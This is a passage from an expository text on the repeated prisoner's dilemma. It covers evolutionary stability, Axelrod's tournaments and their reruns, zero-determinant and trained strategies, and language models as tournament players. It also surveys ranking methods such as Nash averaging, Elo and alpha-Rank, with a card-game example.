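Van Veelen and García simulated penalties of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero for each state in a strategy. Average cooperation rose as the penalty fell, approaching the level with no penalty. When the penalty is tiny, Suspicious Tit for Tat is only slightly disadvantaged in a population of defectors, so it can still become common by chance. Chance matters less in larger populations, so they cooperated less at the same penalty.

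### How hard each strategy is to displace

Every strategy can be displaced, but some are harder to displace than others. *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1997) compares strategies by the smallest population share at which each becomes stable. Strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share, and pure defection needs the largest. This supports Axelrod's intuition that reciprocity has an advantage, although Bendor and Swistak reject other parts of his account.

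The 1/17 threshold means that Always Defect needs more than 94% of the population to hold off Tit for Tat. Bendor and Swistak's result is compatible with García and van Veelen's theorem because drift reduces a strategy's share. In a population of Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat keeps defectors from spreading as long as its share stays above 5/9, but nothing keeps its share above that level.

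A steady supply of new defectors might keep Always Cooperate from replacing Tit for Tat. If a share *z* of the population defects, Tit for Tat earns on average 9*z* more per match than Always Cooperate, so even 1% of defectors gives it a small but regular advantage.

Simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) fit this explanation. The simulated players remember one or two rounds, and their probabilities of cooperating stay between 0.0001 and 0.9999. In one set of runs, a player who cooperated gave up 0.95 to give the other player 1, so mutual cooperation gained each of them little. With 1,000 players, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5% and 5%, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating. With 100 players, higher mutation rates shortened the periods of cooperation.

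Nowak found that cooperation usually ended when drift made reciprocal players too lenient. In large populations, mutation kept strategies diverse, which slowed the drift towards Always Cooperate. At a mutation rate of 1%, about ten of the 1,000 players adopt a random strategy each generation, roughly a hundred times as many as in García and van Veelen's population of 1,024.

These results are the best evidence that cooperation can last while new strategies keep arriving. But a changing community whose members cooperated with one another persisted, so the results don't show that one strategy can last. They also depend on how mutation works. Nowak's mutations favoured probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a version without this bias did much worse. Limiting memory to two rounds also excludes many of the newcomers that the theorem allows.

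### A strategy built to resist invasion

In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) present a strategy called CORE that they say can withstand both direct and indirect invasion. CORE keeps a count that starts at zero and cannot exceed a set threshold, and it cooperates only when the count is at that threshold. The count rises by one after a round in which both players made the same move. After a round in which their moves differed, it falls by one, though never below zero, unless it was at the threshold, in which case it returns to zero.

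Two CORE players with the same threshold defect together until they reach it, then cooperate. After a mistake, they go through the same steps and return to cooperation. Against Always Cooperate, CORE's moves never match its opponent's, so it always defects. Always Cooperate therefore cannot drift into a CORE population as it can into a Tit for Tat population.

Against Always Defect, CORE reaches its threshold, cooperates once, and starts again. If a player who cooperates loses *c* and gives the other player *b*, a defector facing a threshold of *k* collects *b* once every *k* + 1 rounds. Two CORE players each earn nearly *b* − *c* a round, so a player gains nothing by defecting if *k* is at least *c*/(*b* − *c*). Zhang and colleagues prove that CORE is then an equilibrium, but note that this does not make it evolutionarily stable. They tested CORE against several groups of rivals in very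 long matches with occasional mistakes.

| Rivals | How CORE did |
|---|---|
| Six well-known strategies, one at a time | Ahead of three; ahead of Always Defect and one other only with a high enough threshold; slightly behind CURE |
| All 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round | Became common as its threshold rose |
| All 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds | Became common, but needed a higher threshold |
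| 241 strategies from a public tournament library | Consistently ahead when *b* was at least 1.4 times *c* |

In the one-to-one contests, a strategy was ahead if it took over from more than half of the possible starting mixes. CURE, the rival that did slightly better than CORE, defects only when its opponent has defected more often than CURE has by a set margin. In larger groups CORE often overtook CURE through indirect invasion, in which Always Cooperate drifted into CURE populations and CORE then exploited Always Cooperate.

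These tests are wide-ranging, but every list of strategies was fixed in advance, and mutation could only pick from it. Most of the rivals could remember at most two rounds. The best threshold also depended on the rivals. When 50 versions of CORE with thresholds from 1 to 50 competed with each other, a moderate threshold did best.

It is easy to construct two new strategies that could together displace CORE. The first plays like CORE, except that it cooperates forever with anyone who cooperates in both of the first two rounds. CORE players intend to defect in those rounds, so with mistakes in 0.1% of moves, a CORE opponent cooperates in both only about once in a million matches. The first strategy therefore earns almost exactly as much as CORE and can spread by chance. The second strategy cooperates twice and then always defects. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and a threshold of 10, it earns about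 2 a round against the first strategy and 0.18 against CORE, while CORE players earn about 1 against each other. The second strategy can therefore invade once the first makes up more than about 45% of the population.

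## Tournaments across many strategies

A player may never meet the two strategies that could together displace CORE. Tournaments test strategies against opponents that people have written, usually trying to win. Researchers have run tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma since 1979, with up to a few hundred programs in each.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod invited scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to send him programs for playing it. He received 14, added one that moved at random, and ran a round-robin in which each program also played a copy of itself. Every match lasted 200 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200. Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat was the simplest entry and had the highest average score, 504.

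Axelrod called the top eight programs "nice" because they never defected first, except for two that did so in the last two rounds. The eighth-place program averaged 472 points, while the ninth, which was not nice, averaged only 401.

Nice programs scored about 600 against one another, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs. Axelrod called two of the lower-ranked programs "kingmakers" because they largely determined that ranking. Tit for Tat scored 597 against each of them, while the other seven nice programs averaged 343 against one and 277 against the other. Without the matches against the two kingmakers, Tit for Tat would have dropped from first to eighth. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints all the match scores.

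Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament, this time from the public as well. Tit for Tat won again in a field of 63 programs, although entrants knew it had won the first. They did not know how long the matches would be, so they could not plan a defection for the last round. Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. He reported only four, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, worked out from the average that the fifth was probably 156 rounds.

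Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to four qualities. It is nice, which keeps it out of unnecessary conflict. It retaliates, which discourages further defection. It forgives, which allows cooperation to resume. It is also clear enough for an opponent to understand. Axelrod advised players not to envy an opponent's score or be too clever.

### Finishing first without winning a match

Tit for Tat makes its opponent's moves one round late. By the end of a match, it has defected exactly as often as its opponent had before the final round. The scores differ only when one player exploits the other, which puts the exploiter 5 points ahead, so

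opponent's score − Tit for Tat's score = 5 if the opponent defects in the last round, and 0 otherwise.

Tit for Tat never outscores an opponent and never finishes more than 5 points behind one, however long the match. It can still win a tournament because the ranking depends on total points, and most of its matches are high-scoring draws.

In the first tournament, Johann Joss entered a version of Tit for Tat that defected about one time in ten when it would otherwise have cooperated. Against real Tit for Tat, each of these defections started a run of retaliation, and Joss's program won by 230 to 225. Going by the match scores, it beat 12 of its 14 opponents and drew with the other two, but it came 12th with an average score of 304.

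### Strategies built to stay ahead

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that control the relationship between the two players' scores. A zero-determinant strategy looks back one round and sets its probabilities of cooperating so that the long-run averages satisfy a fixed linear equation, whatever the opponent does. The name comes from a determinant that equals zero in their proof. Extortionate versions take a larger share of any gain above the payoff from mutual defection. With a factor of two, for example, the equation is

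own average − 1 = 2 × (opponent's average − 1).

One strategy that enforces this cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited and 1/3 after exploiting the opponent, and never cooperates after mutual defection. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the long-run shares of rounds with these four outcomes, in that order. The strategy cooperates in a share *a* + *b* of all rounds. Each move depends on the previous outcome, so this share must also equal (8/9)*a* + (1/2)*b* + (1/3)*c*. Setting the two equal and multiplying by 18 gives

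−2*a* − 9*b* + 6*c* = 0.

The strategy's average minus 1 is 2*a* − *b* + 4*c*, and the opponent's is 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives −2*a* − 9*b* + 6*c*, which is zero by the equation.

The extortioner can enforce this equation against every opponent but cannot make an opponent earn more than 1. The table gives long-run averages per round.

| Opponent | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns | Tit for Tat would earn |
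|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 3.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 2.71 | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| Tit for Tat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Another extortioner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always Defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the long run, Tit for Tat always averages the same score as its opponent, and under the equation the two scores can be equal only at 1 point a round. Tit for Tat would have cooperated throughout, so by trying to exploit it, the extortioner earns 2 points a round less than it would have by cooperating.

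In large tournaments too, a strategy can beat most of its opponents without ranking near the top by average score. When Harper and colleagues ran 176 strategies against one another, an extortionate strategy with a factor of four typically beat 151 of its 175 opponents, and one with a factor of two beat 146, but neither was among the top 15 by average score. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that such strategies do badly because they try to exploit everyone. The strategies would need a longer memory to return to cooperation with opponents who resist.

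Zero-determinant strategies can also be generous. If 3 replaces 1 in the equation, the strategy's score falls below the full-cooperation score by twice as much as its opponent's does. Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's second field with the entrants from a 2012 tournament run by Stewart and Plotkin. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first with 2.834 points a round, and Tit for Tat came fourth with 2.812. The other zero-determinant strategies were spread across the ranking.

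### Rerunning the second tournament

Axelrod's second tournament was a single run, and some of the programs made random choices, so luck may have affected the result. The code that ran the tournament is lost, but the Fortran code for the 63 programs survives. Knight and colleagues got the programs working again with minimal changes and ran the tournament 25,000 times.

Tit for Tat came first in 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original tournament, came first in 31%, and seven others won the rest. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat but has ways to escape from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and starts defecting if the opponent seems to be moving at random or hardly cooperating. With different random numbers, this fairly complicated program might have won Axelrod's tournament.

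The rest of the ranking changed little. Forty programs changed places, mostly by one to three positions. Danny Champion's program fell the furthest, from second to 12th. Knight and colleagues had corrected an error in its code that let information from one match carry over into the next, but they could not tell whether the error had affected the original result.

The programs in this field cooperated on 75% of their moves, which suited Tit for Tat. Axelrod had also found that a program's scores against five opponents accounted for 98% of the variation in average scores, and the figure in the rerun was 96%. Changing a few influential opponents could therefore change the ranking considerably.

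Knight and colleagues tested whether a few more entries would have changed the winner. They took 209 strategies from Axelrod-Python, a public library of programs for the game, and added every possible group of one to four of them to the original field.

| Newcomers added | Possible groups | Tit for Tat first | Borufsen's program first | A newcomer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
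| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | about 1.5 million | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | about 77 million | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

The 84.7% is not directly comparable with the 63% in the reruns. Knight and colleagues repeated each match length 250 times for the larger fields, which removes much of the effect of luck. The added programs almost never won, but even four of them made up only 6% of the field. They mostly affected which of the original programs came first.

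Larger changes hurt Tit for Tat more. When 1% of moves went wrong, the cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. This is a harsh test, because the programmers would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

When all 209 library strategies were added to the original 63, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the originals, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it came from computer search. The originals did better when errors were added to the full field, with the best of them coming fifth when 1% of moves went wrong and third when 5% did. Some of Axelrod's entrants seem to have prepared for conditions, such as errors, that his tournament did not have.

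### Changing the format, the measure and the payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues kept the programs and match scores from the first tournament and changed the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and calculated the result for every possible division. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. The programs that had originally finished second and sixth won 30% and 25% of them, respectively.

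Those were the two nice programs that defected in the last two rounds. Each earned 600 points against Tit for Tat, which earned 595, and a final between nice programs was often decided by a difference that small. The result therefore depends on both the two-stage format and a known match length, and Axelrod removed the known length from his second tournament. The reanalysis shows that his first ranking was fragile, but it does not show that Tit for Tat would do as badly in a two-stage tournament with an unknown match length.

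Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit for Tat came last, since it cannot win a match, and this ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking by points (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional errors, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points. Someone who wants to beat each opponent should therefore choose a different strategy from someone who wants points. Other ways of ranking need more explanation because results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

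Less evidence exists on how payoffs affect which strategy wins. In an early set of experiments with people, prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50 produced the least cooperation. With these payoffs, an opponent who defects only in the last of 200 rounds reduces Tit for Tat's total from 200 to 149, compared with 600 to 597 under the usual payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues conjectured that Tit for Tat might not win a tournament with payoffs this extreme, but did not run one. They cite simulations Kretz published in 2011, in which different payoffs produced different winners.

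### Training strategies on the field

If the best strategy depends on the field, a designer can tune a program to a particular field. Harper and colleagues did this with several general designs, including lookup tables, finite automata and small neural networks. For most designs, they used an evolutionary algorithm that started with 40 versions, scored each against the training opponents, kept the best ten, and filled the other places with altered copies and combinations. After 500 generations, they entered the best version in the tournament.

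The trained strategies took the top 11 places among 176 entrants in 200-round matches without errors. The leader, a lookup table, scored 2.955 points a round. It chose each move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, which gave 64 possible combinations. The best human-designed strategy came 12th with 2.857. Harper and colleagues repeated the tournament 50,000 times, and the lookup table never finished below eighth, while Tit for Tat never came first.

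The lookup table typically won only 48 of its 175 matches. The best trained strategies never defected first, cooperated with other strong programs and quickly punished weaker ones. This fits Axelrod's advice to be nice and not envious, but not his advice against being clever. One trained strategy that remembered only the previous round came tenth, so a long memory helped but was not essential. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) reports a similar advantage for longer memory in simulated evolving populations, where strategies that remember two rounds made up 61% of the players.

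Harper and colleagues called these strategies dominant because they finished first, but that result depended on familiar conditions. The strategies had been trained against many of the opponents they met in the tournament. When 5% of moves went wrong, the Desired Belief Strategy, which a person had designed to allow for errors, came first and won about three-quarters of the repetitions. Strategies trained with errors came second and third. The Desired Belief Strategy did not win at 1% noise, though its designers could adjust it for the amount of noise expected.

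### Four kinds of tournament

Glynatsi and colleagues tested how well strategies carry over from one setting to another. In each of 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from the library and ran four tournaments with them, or 45,600 in all. Standard tournaments had a fixed number of rounds and no errors. Noisy tournaments had errors, random-ending tournaments had a fixed chance of stopping after each round, and the fourth kind had both errors and a random ending.

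To compare results from fields of different sizes, they divided each strategy's rank by the largest possible rank:

*r* = *R*/(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of entrants and *R* is 0 for the winner and *N* − 1 for the last. A strategy's overall result in each kind of tournament is its median *r*. For the three kinds with noise or random endings, their main rankings use only tournaments in which neither probability was above 10%. This left about 1,150 noisy tournaments, a similar number with random endings, and 117 with both.

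The table shows the places of the four leaders and of one strategy that led in none of the four kinds.

| Strategy | Standard | Noisy | Random ending | Noisy with random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved HMM 5 | 1st | 9th | 4th | below 15th |
| DBS | 13th | 1st | below 15th | below 15th |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 2nd | 14th | 1st | below 15th |
| Raider | below 15th | below 15th | below 15th | 1st |
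| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 4th |

A different strategy led each kind of tournament. Evolved HMM 5 is a trained strategy with five internal states that moves partly at random, and Evolved FSM 16 is a trained automaton with 16 states. Raider, a strategy that looks back three rounds, ranked first when matches had both errors and random endings but was outside the top 15 in every other setting.

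Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no single strategy performed well in every variation. This seems too strong, given their results for Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05. It has the same design as Evolved FSM 16, but Harper and colleagues trained it in matches where 5% of moves went wrong. It was in the top four in every variation. Its worst median *r* was 0.048, so even in that variation it finished in roughly the top 5% of the field at least half the time. Exposure to errors seems to have made it less dependent on the details of its training.

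This is good evidence that a strategy can do well in several settings, but not that it would do well against all opponents. All the fields came from the same library, which also supplied the strategy's training opponents. The median also doesn't show the tournaments that went badly, and there are far fewer results for the fourth kind than for the others.

In most kinds of tournament, the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. Glynatsi and colleagues think this may help explain Tit for Tat's early success, since copying an opponent brings a player's cooperation rate close to the opponent's. Generosity after an opponent's defection helped more when errors were common, and prompt retaliation helped more when matches could end soon. These are correlations across one collection of programs, so a new strategy with the same traits would not necessarily win.

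BackStabber and DoubleCrosser, two of the highly placed strategies in tournaments with a fixed length, used the known number of rounds to defect in the last two. They missed the top 15 when the ending was random. The strategies that defected at the end of matches in Axelrod's first tournament also relied on the match length being known, in that case 200 rounds.

### Language models among the classic strategies

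In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, in tournaments alongside ten classic strategies. Each tournament started with 24 players, two copies each of the ten strategies, a Google model (Gemini) and an OpenAI model. The language models chose each move after reading the rules, the chance of the match ending and the moves so far. After every round-robin, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. Each tournament had five of these phases.

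| Chance of ending after each round | Models | Most copies in the last phase | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Older | Win-stay, lose-shift 6, Grim 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | Newer | Bayesian strategy 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | Older | Tit for Tat 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | Newer | All tied on 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | Newer | Gemini 16, Suspicious Tit for Tat 8 | 16 | 0 |

The Bayesian strategy estimates which of four simple types it is facing and plays the best response to that type. It did best in long matches against the newer models, but when matches were very short and left little time to learn, it had disappeared by the fourth phase.

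The 75% tournament gives the clearest result. Its continuation probability is 0.25, just above the one-fifth at which Always Defect becomes dominant, and Always Defect is a best response to both Grim and Tit for Tat. Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves, while the OpenAI model cooperated in 96%. The OpenAI model lost all its copies by the third phase, although it had done slightly better than Gemini when matches were long. Suspicious Tit for Tat survived because it opens with a defection and many matches lasted only one round.

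Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the result at a 25% chance of ending as a stable balance, but their method may explain much of the stability. They divided each strategy's score by the average, squared the result, multiplied it by the strategy's number of copies and rounded to a whole number. By this rule, a strategy with two copies needed a score about 12% above the average to gain a third, or about 13% below it to lose one. Smaller differences had no effect. They ran each tournament only once, so the change of leader between the two 10% tournaments could be due to chance. The models were small, and companies have since released several newer generations.

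In a follow-up study, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write complete strategies as programs instead of choosing moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of instruction. The strategies played 1,000-round matches. Then, in a simulated population of 12, players copied the attitudes that scored well until only one attitude remained.

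With equal numbers of the three attitudes at the start and no errors, the cooperative attitude took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, and the neutral attitude did in the other two. As in Axelrod's tournaments, cooperative strategies did well because they scored highly with each other. Under the plainest instructions, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned about 3 points a round from each other, while its aggressive ones earned about 1 against any opponent. When 10% of moves went wrong, aggression took over more often in all 12 combinations. If aggressive players also started with two-thirds of the population, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance.

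Both studies found Gemini models relatively aggressive and OpenAI models relatively cooperative, but Zúñiga Bolívar found large differences between two Google models. Each model in that study translated its own strategies into code, so differences in programming skill could have affected the results. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences in cooperation between companies and between generations of model.

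A single language model may act as more than one type of opponent, depending on how the game is presented. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models to play strategically and maximise their payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They gave the same description as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but moved another model's rate by only 1 point.

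## Ranking strategies when results run in circles

A tournament ranking puts all entrants in a single order, even when match results run in a circle. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so nothing in the rules makes one of them better than another. Ranking them by average score can still produce a winner, but which one wins depends on how many entrants play each move.

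### How copies change the winner

Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and every entrant plays the whole field, including a copy of itself. With one entrant each for rock, paper and scissors, all three average 0. If two more scissors entrants join, rock wins three of its five matches and loses one, while paper wins one and loses three.

| Field | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
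| One of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three scissors, one rock, one paper | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Three papers, one rock, one scissors | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Three rocks, one paper, one scissors | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Each of the three strategies comes first in one of these fields, though the strategies themselves don't change. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in a version of the game with uneven payoffs. Rock had the highest average when they sampled mixtures of the three strategies evenly, and scissors did when most of the mixtures were close to paper.

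Whether this is a fault depends on why the extra scissors are there. If 60% of the people a player will meet play scissors, rock is the best response and deserves first place, but if one programmer submitted three versions of the same program, rock leads only because of the duplicates. The public library of prisoner's dilemma programs contains several versions of some designs, so such duplicates are common. They can also affect more elaborate ranking methods. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports a simulation in which adding eight copies to a field of eight generally made ranking algorithms less accurate about the original eight, particularly the top three.

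### Building an empirical game

Rock, paper, scissors has three strategies, but nobody can list every strategy for an auction or a game of Go. Researchers therefore build an empirical game, a payoff table for a few whole strategies:

1. They choose the strategies, such as three bidding programs.
2. They simulate every combination many times, or collect records of real play.
3. They enter the average payoffs in a table.
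4. They analyse the table as if choosing a program were a single move.

With six players and three strategies, there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to assign strategies to players. In a symmetric game, however, a player's payoff depends only on how many players use each strategy, so each row of the table can be a count, such as four players using the first strategy and two using the third. For *p* players and *k* strategies, the number of rows is

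(*p* + *k* − 1)! / (*p*! × (*k* − 1)!),

which is 28 here. The single row with two players on each strategy replaces 90 of the 729 assignments. With ten players, 66 rows replace 59,049.

The entries in the table are estimates, but Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that small errors have a limited effect. If every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one, a player at an equilibrium of the estimated table can gain at most 2ε by switching strategy. Switching appears to gain nothing there, and the estimate can be too low by at most ε for the new strategy and too high by at most ε for the old one.

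Hoeffding's inequality gives a standard bound on how much simulation this takes. The 28 rows contain 63 payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, about 1,570 plays of each row are enough to put all 63 within 0.05 of their true values with 95% confidence. At that accuracy, no player could gain more than 0.1 by switching. Halving the error takes four times as many plays.

The guarantee covers only the strategies in the table, and adding another can create a cycle. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, found no cycles among seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but a cycle appears when the table also includes Zen, an unrelated Go program. The AlphaGo version with only a value network beat the one with only a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games.

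### Separating strength from cycles

Most real tables of results combine general strength with cycles. Suppose A beats B by 1.2 on average, B beats C by 1.2, and C beats A by 0.6. Counting a draw against itself, A averages 0.2, B averages 0 and C averages −0.2. If these averages fully determined the results, A would beat B by 0.2, B would beat C by 0.2 and A would beat C by 0.4. Subtracting these margins from the actual results leaves a pure cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1.

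| Match | Result | Difference in average score | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B against C | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C against A | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that any two-player zero-sum table in which both sides choose from the same strategies splits this way. If *r*ᵢ is the average payoff of strategy *i*, then

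payoff of *i* against *j* = (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) + *c*ᵢⱼ,

where the cyclic terms *c*ᵢⱼ add up to zero for each strategy. Ranking by average score uses the *r* values and throws the *c* values away.

The Elo system, which chess uses to rate players, has the same limitation. It predicts the chance of winning from the difference between two ratings, so it gives rock, paper and scissors equal ratings and predicts an even contest every time. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates only if the cyclic part is zero, after converting the win rates to the logarithm of the odds. They also tried an extended version in which each player has two extra numbers describing its place in a cycle. Fitted to eight Go programs, the two systems gave these predictions for the cycle described above:

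| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Extra numbers always allow a closer fit, but Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches.

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues describe both parts with one game, called the disc game. Each strategy is a point in a plane, and the payoff of (*x*₁, *x*₂) against (*y*₁, *y*₂) is *x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁. Three points spaced evenly around a circle behave like rock, paper and scissors. Points on a straight line, such as (*r*, 1), give a payoff of *r* − *r*′, which depends only on the difference in strength. Essentially any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is a sum of disc games or can be very closely approximated by one.

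### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a ranking that copies cannot distort, which they call Nash averaging. Applied to the field with three scissors, it works as follows:

1. Two imaginary players each choose a mix of the five entrants, and each player's payoff is the average result of one mix against the other.
2. The equilibrium mixes give rock one third, paper one third and the scissors entrants one third between them. Any division of that last third will do.
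3. To pick one equilibrium, the method takes the most even division, which gives each scissors entrant one ninth.
4. Each entrant's score is its average payoff against that mix. Rock loses to paper a third of the time and beats scissors a third of the time, so it scores 0, and so do all the others.

The result is a five-way tie, just as it was a three-way tie without the copies.

One weakness of Nash averaging is that its scores can jump when the data barely change. In the A, B and C example, if the cyclic part stays at 1 and the strength gap between neighbours widens from 0.49 to 0.51, C's tiny advantage over A becomes a tiny disadvantage, so A now beats both B and C. The equilibrium moves from an almost equal mix of A and C to A alone, and B's score falls from 0 to −1.51.

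Every entrant that the equilibrium uses ties for first place, so the method often doesn't separate the leaders. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players and 54 Atari video games, human play tied with the best programs, although many programs had higher average scores. In that setting, the second imaginary player chooses the hardest mix of games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the scores may then depend on only a few tasks, even when there is plenty of data. It adds that a method unaffected by copies offers no way to give an important task more weight.

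Nash averaging also discards useful information about opponents if scissors players really are three times as common. Average score suits a player who has a fair sample of the opponents they will face, while Nash averaging suits one who has no idea which opponents will turn up.

The method also works only for two-player zero-sum games, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Marris and colleagues extended it with deviation ratings. They imagine a mediator who draws a strategy for every player from known probabilities, chosen so that a player who ignored the mediator and committed to one strategy would lose as much as possible. A strategy's rating is the average change in payoff from committing to it, which is never above zero. Adding copies of a strategy leaves the ratings unchanged with any number of players. Ties remain common. In August 2024 results for language models on 18 kinds of task,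 four models with different strengths shared first place.

### α-Rank

Omidshafiei and colleagues take a different approach and rank strategies by how long a simulated population would spend using each one. Their method, α-Rank, handles games with many players and payoffs that don't sum to zero, and it always gives a single answer. For a two-player symmetric game it has four steps:

1. Everyone in a population of *m* individuals uses the same strategy.
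2. One individual switches to another strategy, chosen at random.
3. The newcomer's strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before anyone else experiments.
4. The process repeats indefinitely, and a strategy's score is the share of time the population spends on it.

Let *d* be the newcomer's payoff against an established player minus the established player's payoff in the same match. The probability of a takeover is

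(1 − e^(−α*d*)) / (1 − e^(−*m*α*d*)),

or 1/*m* if *d* is zero. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs matter. When α is large, a newcomer that beats the established strategy almost always takes over, and one that loses almost never does.

In the field with three scissors, each newcomer is equally likely to be any of the four other entrants. A population of rock players changes only when the newcomer is paper, one time in four. A population of paper players changes when the newcomer is any of the scissors, three times in four. A population of scissors players gives way to rock one time in four. Since the population must leave each kind of strategy as often as it arrives,

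¼ × (time on rock) = ¾ × (time on paper) = ¼ × (time on scissors).

The population therefore spends 3/7 of its time on rock, 1/7 on paper and 1/7 on each of the three copies of scissors. Rock ranks first, as it did by average score, so α-Rank doesn't solve the problem of copies. With one entrant of each kind, each would get 1/3.

The ranking also depends on α. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried a biased version of the game whose equilibrium plays rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. The three strategies tied at small values of α, paper led at intermediate values, and they tied again at large ones. The recommended procedure is to raise α until the ranking stops changing. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that the method matches its theoretical basis exactly only when α is infinite. At infinite α, only the direction of each result counts, so a narrow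 win counts as much as a large one, and a small error in the payoff table can reverse which strategy takes over.

α-Rank is most useful for finding which strategies a population would abandon for good. In a table of 56 snapshots from the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, the final snapshot held 39% of the time. A snapshot from 86% of the way through training came fifth, above several later ones. In a table of ten programs for simulated soccer, six survived and many cycles linked them.

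### The most popular deck in a card game

Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, built an empirical game from Pokémon Trading Card Game tournaments with at least 50 players, held between January 29 and February 19, 2026. Players choose a deck before the event, so each type of deck is a complete strategy. The table covers 14 types, making up 69.5% of the field. Five of them illustrate how weakly popularity, results and equilibrium weight are related.

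| Deck | Share of players | Win rate against the 14 types | Weight in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragapult Dusknoir | 15.5% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Gholdengo Lunatone | 9.9% | 47.8% | 9.1% |
| Grimmsnarl Froslass | 5.1% | 52.7% | 34.3% |
| Mega Absol Box | 5.0% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| Raging Bolt Ogerpon | 3.3% | 47.9% | 29.4% |

Dragapult, the most played deck, gets no weight in the equilibrium because it would win only 46.0% of games against the equilibrium mix, where the best decks win 50%. Raging Bolt had a slightly below-average record that month but gets more than a quarter of the equilibrium weight, because it beats Mega Absol 67.3% of the time. Grimmsnarl was the best pick for a player who knew that month's field, but a player expecting well-prepared opponents should have mixed several decks.

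Ramos and Soria call Dragapult's record a paradox, which overstates it a little. They count a tie as a third of a win, so the average win rate across the 14 types was 48.0%, and Dragapult was only 1.3 points below it. The evidence for leaving Dragapult out of the equilibrium is stronger. Ramos and Soria redrew every win rate 10,000 times from its range of uncertainty, and Dragapult got no weight in 77.9% of the resulting equilibria. The exact list of decks in the original equilibrium is much less certain, since it reappeared in only 2.1%.

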